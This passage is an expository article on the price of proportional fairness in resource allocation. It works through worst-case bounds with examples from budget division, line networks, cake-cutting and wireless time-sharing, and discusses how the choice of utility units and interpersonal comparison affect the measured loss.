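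The short proof also works without convexity. Apart from the fairness condition, it assumes only that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each player could reach 1. The stronger bound therefore also holds for non-convex sets that contain a point meeting the condition. Many non-convex sets contain no such point, and the loss can then come arbitrarily close to 100%, even with two players.

Compactness ensures that the allocations in the proof exist, and utilities must not be negative because the proof takes square roots of the yᵢ.

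The proof uses the assumption of equal maximum achievable utilities in the second bracket, where it counts at least 1/n for every job left undone. Without that assumption, a player who could never get more than 0.01 is guaranteed only 0.01/n, so the lower bound on the fair total is much smaller. This is how the price could reach 49.5% in the earlier example of a resource worth 100 to one player and 1 to the other.

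### The worst case and the typical case

The theorem bounds the price for all problems with n players, and the price of a particular problem can be anywhere from zero up to that bound. In the machine example with 100 players, if the jobs take 36 seconds, 72 seconds, 108 seconds and so on up to an hour, the greatest total is about 13.6, the fair total is about 5.2, and the price is 62%. If the lengths are instead evenly spaced between 30 minutes and an hour, the price is about 30%. The bound is 81% in both cases. It can be far above the true price, but the first example shows that large losses do not require a contrived set of jobs.

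The price of proportional fairness is zero when the players are interchangeable. Nicosia and colleagues call a problem symmetric if any feasible list of utilities remains feasible when the players swap utilities. Suppose two players had different fair utilities, a and b. Swapping them would multiply one utility by b/a and the other by a/b. These factors sum to more than 2, so the swap would violate the fairness condition. The fair utilities must therefore be equal, and the fairness condition then implies that no feasible allocation has a larger total. With 100 interchangeable players the loss is zero, although the theorem's upper bound is 81%.

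Players can also be alike only on average, as in Glazner and Leshem's (2026) *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, where each player's value for each indivisible good is an independent random draw from the same distribution. In the worst case, the price of max-min fairness approaches 100% as the number of players grows. In these random problems, it instead tends to zero as players and goods increase together, provided that extremely high values are rare enough. If 1,000 players share 1,000 goods and the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-off player gets a good worth about 0.993, so another allocation could add very little total utility.

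The result also holds for the allocation that maximises the product of utilities. Its average utility is at least the geometric mean of the utilities, which is at least the worst-off player's utility under max-min fairness. In these large random problems, that player's utility is close to the average under the utilitarian allocation.

In the machine examples, the loss arises mainly because some players need far more of the resource than others to produce the same utility. Random problems with independent draws lack this feature, because a player who values one good little is likely to value another highly. The result is therefore a poor guide to problems in which the same few players always need the least resource per unit of utility.

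Budget division shows a similar gap between worst and average cases. A group decides how to divide a fixed budget among m projects, and each member's utility depends on how much goes to projects that the member approves of. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that maximising the sum of logarithms achieves at least a constant multiple of 1/√m of the greatest total utility. This bound also involves a square root, but of the number of projects rather than the number of people. The conditional utilitarian rule, which spends each member's equal share of the budget on the most popular projects that the member approves of, has a worst-case guarantee of the same order. When Michorzewski and colleagues sampled problems from several probabilistic models, this rule achieved very high total utility on average.

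## The worst cases, and the exact bound for every number of players

Budget division also gives a small example where proportional fairness loses as much utility as the 2011 theorem allows. Nine people divide a budget of 1 among seven projects, and each person's utility is the share of the budget spent on the project they like. Three people like the same project, and each of the other six likes a project that nobody else does. Each person's maximum utility is 1, since the planner could spend the whole budget on the project that person likes.

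Money spent on the joint project benefits three people, and money spent on any other project benefits one. The utilitarian planner therefore spends everything on the joint project, which gives a total utility of 3 and leaves six people with nothing.

To find the proportionally fair split, let y be the share of each of the six separate projects. The joint project gets the remaining 1 − 6y, and the planner maximises

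3 log(1 − 6y) + 6 log y.

The derivative is zero when 18/(1 − 6y) = 6/y, which gives y = 1/9 and leaves 1/3 for the joint project. The split would be the same if each person controlled a ninth of the budget and the three who want the joint project pooled their shares. Those three people each have a utility of 1/3 and the other six each have 1/9, for a total of 5/3. The price of fairness is (3 − 5/3)/3 = 4/9, or 44.4%, which equals the theorem's bound for nine players.

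The whole loss comes from the two thirds of the budget spent on the six separate projects, which produces a utility of 2/3 there and would produce 2 if the planner moved it to the joint project. As with the 100 jobs on the machine, the price is highest when a few people need little of the resource for each unit of utility and many need much more. The price would be 38.9% if only two of the nine people shared a project, and 41.7% if four did.

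With n people, m of whom share a project, the joint project gets m/n of the budget and the fair total is m × m/n + (n − m)/n. The greatest total is m. Dividing the first by the second gives

fair total ÷ greatest total = m/n + 1/m − 1/n.

This is the expression from the proof of the 2011 theorem, with the whole number m in place of T.

### The same loss in a network and in a division of goods

Bertsimas and colleagues reach their bound with a communication network whose links form a line. For nine players, the network has three links, each with a capacity of 1. Three short flows use one link each, and six long flows cross all three. Each player's utility is the rate of their flow. One unit of long traffic takes up a unit of capacity on every link, which could otherwise carry three units of short traffic.

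The utilitarian planner gives each short flow a rate of 1 and the long ones nothing, for a total of 3. The proportionally fair allocation gives each long flow a rate of 1/9. Together the long flows use two thirds of every link, which leaves 1/3 for each short flow. The total is again 5/3, and the price is 4/9.

Caragiannis and colleagues use a third problem of this kind in their study of cake-cutting. Three divisible goods go to nine people, each of whom values all the goods together at 1. Three are specialists, who each want a different good and value nothing else. The other six are generalists, who value every good at 1/3. The greatest total utility is 3, reached when each specialist gets all of the good they want. In the proportionally fair allocation, each specialist gets only a third of that good, and the generalists share the rest equally. Each generalist gets the equivalent of a third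 of one good, which they value at 1/9.

| Problem with nine players | Three players who are cheap to serve | Six players who are costly to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Like the same project | Like one separate project each |
| Line network | Send traffic over one link each | Send traffic over all three links |
| Three divisible goods | Want one good each | Value all goods equally |
| Utility in the utilitarian allocation | 1 each | 0 |
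| Utility in the proportionally fair allocation | 1/3 each | 1/9 each |

The division of goods has exactly the same utility set as the machine from earlier sections with three 20-minute jobs and six one-hour jobs. In both, the average utility of the group of three plus the total utility of the group of six is at most 1. The network's limit is stricter because it applies to the largest of the three utilities instead of their average. If one short flow stops sending, the long flows can't use the freed capacity because they need all three links, whereas the generalists can use a good that one specialist gives up. This difference does not affect the price of fairness, because both the fair and the utilitarian allocations give the players in the group of three equal utilities.

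The budget problem is even more restricted than the network problem, because the supporters of the joint project always have equal utilities. Its utility set lies inside the network's and contains the same two allocations.

### The loss comes from guaranteeing everyone a share

These worst cases do not depend on the logarithms. In the budget problem, suppose the planner guarantees only that everyone gets a utility of at least 1/9. Each of the six separate projects must then get at least a ninth of the budget, which leaves at most a third for the joint project, so total utility cannot exceed 5/3. Any rule with this guarantee therefore loses at least 44.4% here.

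Michorzewski and colleagues prove their limit on fair budget rules in this way, using only the guarantee of 1/n, which they call individual fair share. In cake-cutting, the same condition makes an allocation proportional. They had expected stronger kinds of fairness, such as guarantees for groups of like-minded voters, to lose more utility. In the worst case the loss is nearly the same, with a small difference that shrinks as the number of projects grows, because maximising the sum of logarithms satisfies the strongest of the conditions and still keeps about as much of the total utility as the weakest condition permits.

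The same reasoning sharpens a result of Caragiannis and colleagues. They study the price of proportionality, the ratio of the greatest total utility to the greatest total that a proportional allocation can achieve. For n people dividing goods, they prove that this ratio is at most 2√n − 1, and their example with specialists shows that it can exceed √n/2. For nine people, the largest possible ratio therefore lies between 1.8, the ratio in the example, and 5.

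The 2011 theorem shows that the maximum total utility is at most n/(2√n − 1) times the total of the proportionally fair allocation, or 1.8 times for nine people. The proportionally fair allocation is itself proportional, so the best proportional allocation has at least as great a total, and the same bound applies to it. The example reaches this bound, so the bound is the exact price of proportionality.

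The theorem also bounds the price of envy-freeness for divisible goods, because nobody envies anyone else in the proportionally fair allocation when people's values for goods add up. Caragiannis and colleagues could place this price only between about √n/2 and n − 1/2. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) notes that the 2011 results imply it grows in proportion to √n.

To see why, suppose any given slice of player j's share is worth a to player i and b to player j. Moving the slice from j to i would raise i's utility by the proportion a/pᵢ and lower j's by b/pⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are their fair utilities. The fairness condition therefore requires a/pᵢ ≤ b/pⱼ. Adding up this inequality over all the slices of j's share gives 1 on the right, because the values b add up to pⱼ. So player i values the whole of j's share at no more than pᵢ, the utility i already has.

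Every envy-free division of the goods is proportional, so the specialists' example applies to envy-freeness too. The worst-case loss of total utility is therefore exactly the same for proportionality, envy-freeness and proportional fairness.

### Counting projects instead of people

The budget-division guarantee of Michorzewski and colleagues depends on the number of projects, q. Maximising the sum of logarithms keeps at least 2/√q − 2/q of the greatest total, and for every q there is a problem where it keeps at most 2/√q. In their hard case, k people all like the same project and k² people each like a project of their own. With k = 3, there are 12 people and ten projects. The shared project gets a quarter of the budget, and the total is 3/2, a loss of 50% from the greatest possible total of 3.

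The minimisation in their proof gives a slightly better guarantee, 2/(√q + 1), which they round down to a simpler expression. The better guarantee is exact when √q is a whole number. With nine projects it is 1/2, which is the ratio for a group of 12 in which four people share a project and the other eight have one each.

When many people vote on a few projects, a bound based on the number of projects is much stronger than one based on the number of people. If 1,000 residents divide a budget among nine projects, the 2011 theorem allows a loss of up to 94%, while the bound based on projects allows at most 50%. Replacing each of the 12 people in the example above with 80 people who have the same tastes would leave every project's share unchanged, so the price of fairness would stay at 50%, as it would for any other number of copies.

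Everyone in these worst cases likes exactly one project, and Michorzewski and colleagues point out that fairness and total utility conflict most when voters are this inflexible. They give an example with four voters and four projects, a to d. Three voters like project a and one other project each (b, c or d), and the fourth likes b, c and d. The utilitarian planner spends everything on a. The proportionally fair planner spends 63% on a and divides the rest almost equally, which loses 12% of the total utility. The project bound allows a loss of 33% here, and the theorem for four players allows 25%.

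In simulations with 1,000 voters and 50 projects, the average loss was between 4% and 15%, depending on the method used to generate the voters' preferences. The largest loss in any draw was 34%, compared with a worst case of 75% for 50 projects.

### Why some numbers of players cannot reach the 2011 bound

In the worst case for nine players, three need less of the resource than the others. For three players, reaching the 2011 bound of 17.9% would take √3, or about 1.73, such players. On the machine, each would have a job of 1/√3 hours, or 34.6 minutes. Two such jobs take 69 minutes, so in one hour the utilitarian planner could finish one and 73% of the other.

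The price cannot reach the bound because the partly done job, like the cut item in the knapsack, can have only one length. If the second job takes 34.6 minutes and the third an hour, the price is 14.1%. If both take an hour, it is 12.6%. If the first two jobs take 30 minutes each, so that both fit, and the third takes an hour, the price is 1/6, or 16.7%, the highest possible with three players.

The corresponding network has two links, two short flows and one long flow. The fair planner gives the long flow a rate of 1/3 and each short flow 2/3, for a total of 5/3. The greatest possible total is 2.

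### The exact bound for three or more players

Cao and colleagues found the exact bound for every number of players. For n ≥ 3 players with equal maximum achievable utilities, it is

1 − the smallest value of (m/n + 1/m − 1/n), where m is a whole number from 1 to n.

A line network with m links, m short flows and n − m long flows reaches the bound, as do the matching budget and goods problems. Going from m to m + 1 changes the expression in brackets by 1/n − 1/(m(m + 1)), so the expression falls as long as m(m + 1) is less than n. It is therefore smallest when m is the whole number nearest to √n.

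*The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, is marked as submitted to *Management Science*, and the June 2025 version is marked as submitted to *Operations Research*. No journal version seems to have appeared. A fairly short argument about the machine confirms the bound for equal maxima, so that bound does not depend on the outcome of peer review.

By the knapsack argument, it is enough to consider n jobs on one machine, each between 1/n of an hour and a full hour long. The utilitarian planner does the shortest first, so when the hour ends, some jobs are finished, at most one is partly done, and the rest have not started. The planner's problem can then become worse in several steps, none of which raises the ratio of the fair total to the greatest total:

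1. Lengthen every job that has not started to a full hour. The greatest total stays the same and the fair total falls.
2. Give the finished jobs equal lengths without changing the time they take together. The greatest total stays the same. The fair total falls or stays the same, because equal lengths have the smallest sum of reciprocals.
3. Change the length w of the partly done job. Both totals equal a constant plus another constant times 1/w, so the ratio moves in only one direction as w grows. It is lowest either when w is a full hour or when w is as short as possible.

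If w is as short as possible, the job either just fits into the hour or is as short as the finished ones. In the second case, the planner has a set of equal jobs that together run slightly over the hour, and shortening them all until they fit lowers the ratio further. Either way, some number of equal jobs exactly fill the hour and every other job is an hour long, which is the case the formula describes.

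That leaves the possibility that the partly done job takes a full hour. Suppose there is one short job, of length 1/t hours, and all the others take an hour. The greatest total is 2 − 1/t and the fair total is (t + n − 1)/n. This is worse than having two half-hour jobs, for which the ratio is 1/2 + 1/n, only if

t² − 3t + n/2 + 1 < 0.

The left-hand side is smallest at t = 3/2, where it equals n/2 − 5/4, so it can be negative only with two players. Similar algebra for two or more short jobs shows that some number of equal jobs that exactly fill the hour always does at least as badly.

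| Players n | 2011 bound | Exact bound | Job lengths that reach the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | One of 44 minutes, one of 60 |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | Two of 30 minutes, one of 60 |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | Two of 30 minutes, two of 60 |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | Two of 30 minutes, three of 60 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 33.3% | Two of 30 minutes, four of 60 |

For three or more players, the gap between the two bounds is (m − √n)²/(nm), where m is the whole number nearest to √n. The gap is zero when n is a square. Cao and colleagues show that it has a local peak whenever n is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as 6 or 12, since √n is then almost halfway between them. At these values of n, two different numbers of players with short jobs give the same worst-case price. With six players, three jobs of 20 minutes and three of an hour also give a price of 33.3%. The gap is 1.7 percentage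 points for six players, 0.6 for 12 and 0.3 for 20, so the simpler 2011 formula is accurate enough for most purposes in larger groups.

### Two players

With two players, the formula for larger groups would give a price of zero, because nothing is lost when both jobs take half an hour or both take a full hour. The worst case must lie between these two, where the utilitarian planner leaves one job partly done.

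Let the shorter job take a hours and the longer one w hours, where both lengths are between 1/2 and 1. The fair planner gives each player half an hour, for a total of 1/(2a) + 1/(2w). The utilitarian planner finishes the shorter job and spends the remaining 1 − a hours on the other, for a total of 1 + (1 − a)/w. As before, the ratio of these totals moves in only one direction as w changes. At w = a the jobs are identical and the ratio is 1, the highest it can be, so it is lowest at the other end, where w = 1. There,

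fair total ÷ greatest total = (1 + a) / (2a(2 − a)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a² + 2a − 2 = 0, so a = √3 − 1, or about 0.732 hours. The shorter job takes just under 44 minutes. Substituting this value gives a ratio of (2 + √3)/4, and hence

price of fairness ≤ (2 − √3)/4 ≈ 6.7%.

In this worst case, the fair planner lowers player 1's utility from 1 to 0.68 and raises player 2's from 0.27 to 0.5. The total falls from 1.27 to 1.18.

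The machine example from the first section, with jobs of 45 minutes and an hour, is almost the worst possible for two players, with a price of 6.67% against a maximum of 6.70%. The same limit applies to Nash's two-person bargaining problem when both people's best possible gains are equal or the planner rescales them to be equal.

Caragiannis and colleagues had already found the same number in cake-cutting, where they proved that the price of proportionality for two players is exactly 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072, a relative loss of (2 − √3)/4. Their worst case is a cake with two parts. Player 1 wants only the first part, and player 2 values the first part at √3 − 1 and the second at 2 − √3. If player 1 gets a fraction u₁ of the first part and player 2 gets everything else, player 2's utility is 1 − (√3 − 1)u₁. This is the time limit of the machine with jobs of 44 minutes and an hour, so the two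 problems have the same utility set.

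## Players with unequal maximum utilities, and the choice of units

The bounds in the previous section hold only when every player has the same maximum utility. This is rarely true on a shared wireless channel, because users close to the transmitter can receive data faster than users far away. Suppose n users take turns on the channel, and user i receives data at rate Rᵢ during their turns. If user i has the channel for a fraction tᵢ of the time, their average rate is tᵢ × Rᵢ, so their maximum utility is Rᵢ.

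The planner maximises

(log t₁ + … + log tₙ) + (log R₁ + … + log Rₙ).

The second bracket does not depend on the planner's choice. The first is greatest when all the time shares are equal, because numbers with a fixed sum have the greatest product when they are equal. Each user therefore gets 1/n of the time, whatever their rate, and the fair total is the mean of the rates. The greatest total is the highest rate, which the planner reaches by giving the fastest user all the time. Hence

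price of fairness = 1 − (mean rate)/(highest rate).

With rates of 10 and 1 megabits per second, the two users get 5 and 0.5. The total is 5.5 instead of 10, a loss of 45%. With five users at 54, 54, 24, 11 and 6 megabits per second, the total is 29.8 instead of 54, a loss of 44.8%.

Each user's fair rate, Rᵢ/n, depends on the number of other users but not on their speeds. If the faster of the two users buys better equipment and can receive 100 megabits per second, that user's fair rate rises from 5 to 50 and the slower user still gets 0.5. Nobody is worse off, but the price of fairness rises from 45% to 49.5% because the total rate from serving only the faster user grows by a larger factor than the total under the fair allocation.

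### The 2011 bound for unequal maxima

Bertsimas and colleagues extended their theorem to players with unequal maximum achievable utilities. Write Lmin for the smallest of the maxima, Lmax for the largest and Lsum for the sum of them all. For any convex and compact utility set,

price of fairness ≤ 1 − 1/n − ((2√n − 1)/n) × (Lmin/Lmax) + Lmin/Lsum.

If all the maxima are equal, the last term is 1/n and cancels the second, which leaves the bound for equal maxima.

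The proof divides every player's utility by that player's maximum. This does not change which allocation is proportionally fair, and the theorem for equal maxima now applies. In the rescaled problem each player gets at least 1/n, so the fair utilities have the form 1/n + qᵢ, where qᵢ ≥ 0 is the player's excess over the guarantee. In the original units, the fair total is

F = Lsum/n + L₁q₁ + … + Lₙqₙ.

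Replacing each Lᵢ in front of an excess by Lmin can only lower the right-hand side. The result splits into two parts:

F ≥ (Lsum/n − Lmin) + Lmin × (1 + q₁ + … + qₙ).

The last bracket is the fair total of the rescaled problem. By the theorem for equal maxima, it is at least (2√n − 1)/n times the greatest total of that problem, which is at least T/Lmax. The second part divided by T is therefore at least ((2√n − 1)/n) × (Lmin/Lmax). Since T is at most Lsum, the first part divided by T is at least 1/n − Lmin/Lsum. Subtracting the sum of these two lower bounds from 1 gives the bound.

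The argument loses accuracy in two places. It values every player's excess as if that excess belonged to the player with the smallest maximum. It also uses a different ceiling for T in each part, and in most problems T cannot be close to both. Bertsimas and colleagues said they could not establish whether their bound was tight when the maxima differ.

The 2011 bound is not tight, and for some groups it is looser than the crude bound of 1 − 1/n. If one of nine players has a maximum utility 23.4 times that of each of the others, the 2011 bound reaches its highest value for nine players, 0.897, while the crude bound is 8/9, or 0.889. The smaller of the two is therefore the better bound to use.

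### The exact bound

Cao, Ding and Granot also found the exact bound for unequal maxima. The machine from the earlier sections helps explain it. Each player again has a job that takes between 1/n of an hour and one hour, but finishing player i's job is now worth Lᵢ instead of 1. As before, every convex problem has a corresponding machine problem with a price at least as high, so it remains only to find the job lengths that give the highest price.

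The players are numbered from the largest maximum, L₁, to the smallest, Lₙ. In the worst case, the utilitarian planner finishes the jobs of the first m players, whose lengths are proportional to √Lᵢ, and everyone else's job takes a full hour. The fair planner gives each job 1/n of an hour, so a job of length c contributes Lᵢ/(n × c) to the fair total. Making one of the first m jobs slightly longer and another shorter by the same amount does not change the greatest total, so in the worst case no such exchange can reduce the fair total. This happens when Lᵢ/c² is the same for all m jobs.

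If the favoured jobs exactly fill the hour, the price is

1 − [(√L₁ + … + √Lₘ)² + Lₘ₊₁ + … + Lₙ] / [n × (L₁ + … + Lₘ)].

The other possibility is that the favoured jobs take slightly less than an hour, and the utilitarian planner spends the remaining time on player m + 1, whose job takes a full hour. The exact bound is the highest price that either pattern gives for any m. The formula includes the one for equal maxima as a special case.

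When m = 1, every player in the first pattern has a job that takes a full hour, which is the time-sharing problem. The formula becomes 1 − (mean of the maxima)/(largest maximum), the price given at the start of this section.

For two players, let L be the larger maximum divided by the smaller. Player 2's job takes a full hour and player 1's takes a hours. The fair total is then L/(2a) + 1/2 and the greatest total is L + 1 − a. The ratio of the first to the second is smallest at

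a = √(2L² + L) − L.

At L = 1 this is the job of just under 44 minutes from the previous section. As L grows, player 1's job gets longer, and it reaches a full hour when L² = L + 1, at L ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. It can't get any longer, because player 1 must be able to finish it when the planner ignores player 2. For any larger L, time-sharing is the worst case, and the exact bound is

½ × (1 − L₂/L₁).

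| Larger maximum ÷ smaller | Player 1's job in the worst case | Exact bound | 2011 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 min | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| 1.25 | 50 min | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| 1.5 | 57 min | 16.8% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 60 min | 25% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 60 min | 40% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 60 min | 45% | 49.9% |
| 100 | 60 min | 49.5% | 50.1% |

The gap between the two bounds is widest when the maxima differ by a moderate factor. If one player's maximum utility is twice the other's, the 2011 bound allows a loss of 37.6%, which is 1.5 times the true limit.

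The price also rises quickly in larger groups when one player's maximum differs greatly from the others'. The next table has nine players, eight of whom have a maximum of 1.

| Maximum of the ninth player | Exact bound | 2011 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 23.4 | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 88.0% | 89.3% |

In the last three rows the worst case is again time-sharing. If two of the nine players have a maximum utility of 4, each of them has a 30-minute job in the worst case, and the price is 68.1%.

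The time-sharing price approaches the crude bound of 1 − 1/n when one player's maximum utility is much larger than the others', as explained earlier. The exact bound always lies between the time-sharing price and the crude bound, so it also approaches 1 − 1/n.

The network with three short flows and six long ones, which reached the 2011 bound for equal maxima, does not reach it here. Bertsimas and colleagues considered similar networks in which a unit of short traffic is worth more than a unit of long traffic. If short traffic is worth four times as much, the price in this network is 61.1%. The exact bound for those maxima is 63.9%, and the 2011 bound is 80.6%.

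Unequal maxima do not always lead to a loss. If player 1 wants only a good worth 10 and player 2 wants only a different good worth 1, both rules give each player the good they want, so the price is zero.

### The price depends on the units

If the planner on the wireless channel measures each user's utility as a fraction of that user's highest possible rate, the proportionally fair allocation is still half the time each. Each user's utility is now their share of the time, and these shares add up to 1 under every allocation that uses the channel fully. The price of fairness therefore falls from 45% to zero, although each user receives the same amount of data as before.

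Something similar happens in the machine example with jobs of 45 minutes and an hour, where the fair planner gives each player half an hour. In this table, only the values of the finished jobs change.

| Value of finishing job 1 | Value of finishing job 2 | Greatest total | Fair total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 16.7% |
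| 10 | 1 | 10.25 | 7.17 | 30.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.67 | 43.3% |

For any convex problem, the planner can make the price zero by choosing units in which every fair utility pᵢ equals 1, because no total utility is lost when the fair utilities are equal.

At the other extreme, the planner can multiply one player's utility by an enormous number. The total then consists almost entirely of that player's utility, and the price approaches 1 − pᵢ/Lᵢ, the fraction by which the player falls short of their maximum. The price never exceeds the largest of these fractions, whatever the units, because the fair total is at least the smallest pᵢ/Lᵢ times the sum of the maxima, and the greatest total can't exceed that sum. In the machine example, the price can therefore be anything from zero up to but not including 50%.

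So the price of fairness depends on both the allocation and the rate of exchange between the players' utilities, and it has no definite value unless something fixes that rate. This is awkward for a rule based on Nash's axioms, because Nash required the solution not to depend on the units of utility, and the price depends heavily on them.

### Scaling every maximum to 1

Bertsimas and colleagues consider the assumption of equal maxima only mildly restrictive, because planners in many settings already normalise utilities to make them comparable, typically so that each player's maximum is 1.

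Rescaling utilities so that every player has the same maximum is reasonable when utilities have no unit of their own. If people rate projects or divide 100 points among goods, the size of the numbers reflects how they use the scale, and fixing the range stops anyone from gaining influence by writing larger numbers. Rescaling is also reasonable when the players are equally entitled to full service. A university that shares a computer among research groups may regard finishing one group's job as just as important as finishing another's, however long the jobs are. The price of fairness then measures the loss in jobs finished.

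Economists have also studied the normalised sum as a rule in its own right. The rule scales each person's utility to run from 0 at the worst option to 1 at the best, then adds the scaled utilities. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens called it relative utilitarianism, and in 1999 gave a set of axioms that imply it.

Scaling has two drawbacks. First, a player's unit depends on options that the planner may never choose. When the wireless user's equipment improves from 10 to 100 megabits per second, each megabit they receive counts for a tenth of what it did before, though it is just as useful to them. Second, scaling treats everyone's best outcome as equally important. A patient with a mild headache and a patient recovering from surgery both have a utility of 1 when they get all the painkillers they want.

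When utility has a natural unit, scaling each player's maximum to 1 can hide a real loss. Suppose a health service can divide a budget between two groups of patients. The whole budget would save 10,000 life-years in the first group or 1,000 in the second, and any part of it would save a proportional number. The logarithmic rule splits the budget equally and saves 5,500 life-years. The price of proportional fairness is zero if both maxima are scaled to 1, but 45%, or 4,500 life-years, if utility is measured in life-years. A health minister would need to know the second figure, even if they then decided that an equal split was right.

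*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) gives a guarantee in natural units. A planner has a limited number of places, for instance in a treatment programme, and a predictor that estimates the probability that each person should get one. People belong to two groups of equal size. The planner sets a possibly randomised threshold for each group and measures success by the number of true positives, the places that go to people who should have them. The paper proves that proportionally fair thresholds achieve at least half of the greatest possible number of true positives, minus a term for the predictor's error.

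The factor of one half is the crude bound for two players, here the two groups. The utilities need no scaling, because a true positive counts the same in either group. The guarantee matters because the fair rule may give most of the places to the group the predictor knows less about, where more of them go to the wrong people. For general utility functions, *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* finds no limit on the loss. Since the crude bound covers every convex set of nonnegative utilities, unlimited losses can occur only outside that class.

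Natural units such as money, time and life-years do not fully measure how well off people are. A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, a minute of delay does more harm on a full aircraft than on an empty one, and life-years do not account for how healthy the years are. The planner can say exactly how much money, time or life the fair allocation gives up, but needs a further argument to conclude that people are worse off by the same proportion.

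Delay has another problem, because less delay is better and the planner has to convert it into a utility first. Suppose the schedule with the least delay has a total of 1,000 minutes and a fairer one has 1,100, which is 10% more. If utility is the number of minutes saved compared with a current schedule that has 5,000 minutes of delay, the savings are 4,000 and 3,900, a loss of 2.5%. Both percentages are correct, so anyone who quotes one should also give the baseline.

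### Comparing one person's utility with another's

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. On his view, anyone who adds up utilities is making a value judgement rather than a scientific measurement. Nash's theory needs no such comparisons, since it uses only each person's own choices among lotteries. Someone who accepts both positions can use the logarithmic rule but should not speak of its price, because the total utility it is supposed to reduce has no meaning.

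John Harsanyi defended adding up utilities with a theorem in 1955. It assumes that each individual judges lotteries by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This is a reason to care about the total, but the theorem does not determine the weights, and choosing them is the same problem as choosing the units. The proportionally fair allocation also maximises a weighted sum, with weights 1/pᵢ, so a planner who says that it loses utility has to believe that other weights are the right ones.

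Harsanyi thought people could find those weights by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. People often do this, for example when parents decide which child would enjoy a present more. Harsanyi held that people react in basically similar ways once one allows for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, which makes such guesses reasonable, if fallible.

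Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark objected to the theorem's interpretation. Expected utility theory assigns numbers that describe a person's choices among lotteries. These numbers need not measure how well off the person is, so their sum need not measure total well-being.

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption. If a planner can give an indivisible good to either of two people who would get equal utility from it, the sum of expected utilities is the same whether the planner chooses one of them or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. The logarithmic rule also ranks the coin toss higher when the planner applies it to expected utilities, since (1/2, 1/2) has a greater product than (1, 0). Used this way, the rule is incompatible with Harsanyi's assumptions about society. A planner who finds those assumptions compelling therefore has no reason to use the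 logarithmic rule on expected utilities, and one who agrees with Diamond may doubt that total utility is the right measure of what is lost under the rule.

Rough comparisons are often enough, though. Suppose two groups of patients share a budget, and the planner believes it does about ten times as much good in the first group, but could be wrong by a factor of two either way. The ratio is then between 5 and 20, and the price is between 40% and 47.5%, so the planner knows that the loss is large without knowing the exact ratio. If the planner's best guess is instead that the groups benefit equally, the same uncertainty gives a price between 0 and 25%, and the planner needs a more precise comparison to tell whether the loss is large. Precision matters most when the players' maxima are similar, which is also where the bounds for equal maxima apply.

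### When the logarithm is the true utility

Whether the logarithmic rule wastes utility also depends on how utility is measured. So far, a user's utility on the wireless channel has been the data rate itself, so going from 1 to 2 megabits per second is worth as much as going from 100 to 101. Most users would value the first increase more. If a user's true utility is the logarithm of the rate, every doubling is worth the same, and the sum of the logarithms is the total utility. The proportionally fair allocation then maximises total utility, even though the network carries 45% less data than it could.

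Frank Kelly proved a more general result in 1997, the year before he and his colleagues published their work on sending rates. According to *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, ICIR's guide to research on internet traffic, the network maximises total utility for any concave utilities if it shares capacity in proportion to what users choose to pay. This is proportional fairness weighted by payment.

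In a simple example, two users share a link with a capacity of 10. User 1's utility is 2√x and user 2's is 4√x, both in money, where x is the user's rate. The network charges both the same price per unit of rate, and each user buys until one more unit is worth exactly its price. At a price of about 0.71, they buy rates of 2 and 8, which together use the full capacity. They pay 1.41 and 5.66, the same one-to-four ratio as their rates. The total utility is 14.14, the greatest possible. An unweighted logarithmic rule would give each user 5, for a total of 13.42, a loss of 5.1%.

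Users with logarithmic utilities all choose to pay the same amount. Another unit of rate is worth 1/x to a user who has x, so at a price of 1/x the user pays x × 1/x = 1, whatever the rate. Because the payments are equal, the weights are too, and weighted proportional fairness reduces to ordinary proportional fairness.

The loss of total utility therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. On the wireless channel with rates of 10 and 1, the logarithmic rule gives each user half the time whether utility is the rate, its square root or any other positive power of it, because log(xᵃ) = a × log x. But the rule loses 45% of the maximum total utility if utility is the rate, 11.3% if it is the square root and 1.3% if it is the fourth root.

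Assuming that utility is exactly logarithmic is a strong assumption, and the rule's popularity in networks is not evidence for it. It implies that a user with 10 megabits per second would be indifferent between keeping that rate and a coin toss between 5 and 20. It also implies that a rate of zero is infinitely bad, so no improvement in speed could make up for even a tiny risk of losing the connection. A video call, by contrast, may be useless below a certain rate and hardly improve above it. Its utility is then not concave, so Kelly's result does not cover it.

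A small correction to the utility function can change the conclusion. Suppose true utility is log(1 + x), where x is the rate in megabits per second. This is zero when the rate is zero and close to log x when the rate is high. Equal time shares are then no longer utilitarian or proportionally fair. The utilitarian planner gives the faster user 95% of the time, since the slower user loses little by being almost cut off. The proportionally fair rule, applied to the new utilities, gives the faster user only about 39% of the time, and the price is about 14%.

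The payments in Kelly's result again make it hard to compare users' utilities, because they measure willingness to pay. A wealthy user may pay more for a film than a poor one can for a medical consultation. The network maximises a total in money, in which each person's dollar counts the same.

If the logarithm is the user's actual utility, the rule is also no longer a compromise between fairness and efficiency. It gives the slower user half the time because that maximises total utility, regardless of how utility is distributed. People who choose proportional fairness to protect the worse-off, even if that lowers the total, need utilities that already allow for diminishing returns, and must then accept that the price of proportional fairness may be above zero.

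## Other degrees of fairness, from total utility to max-min

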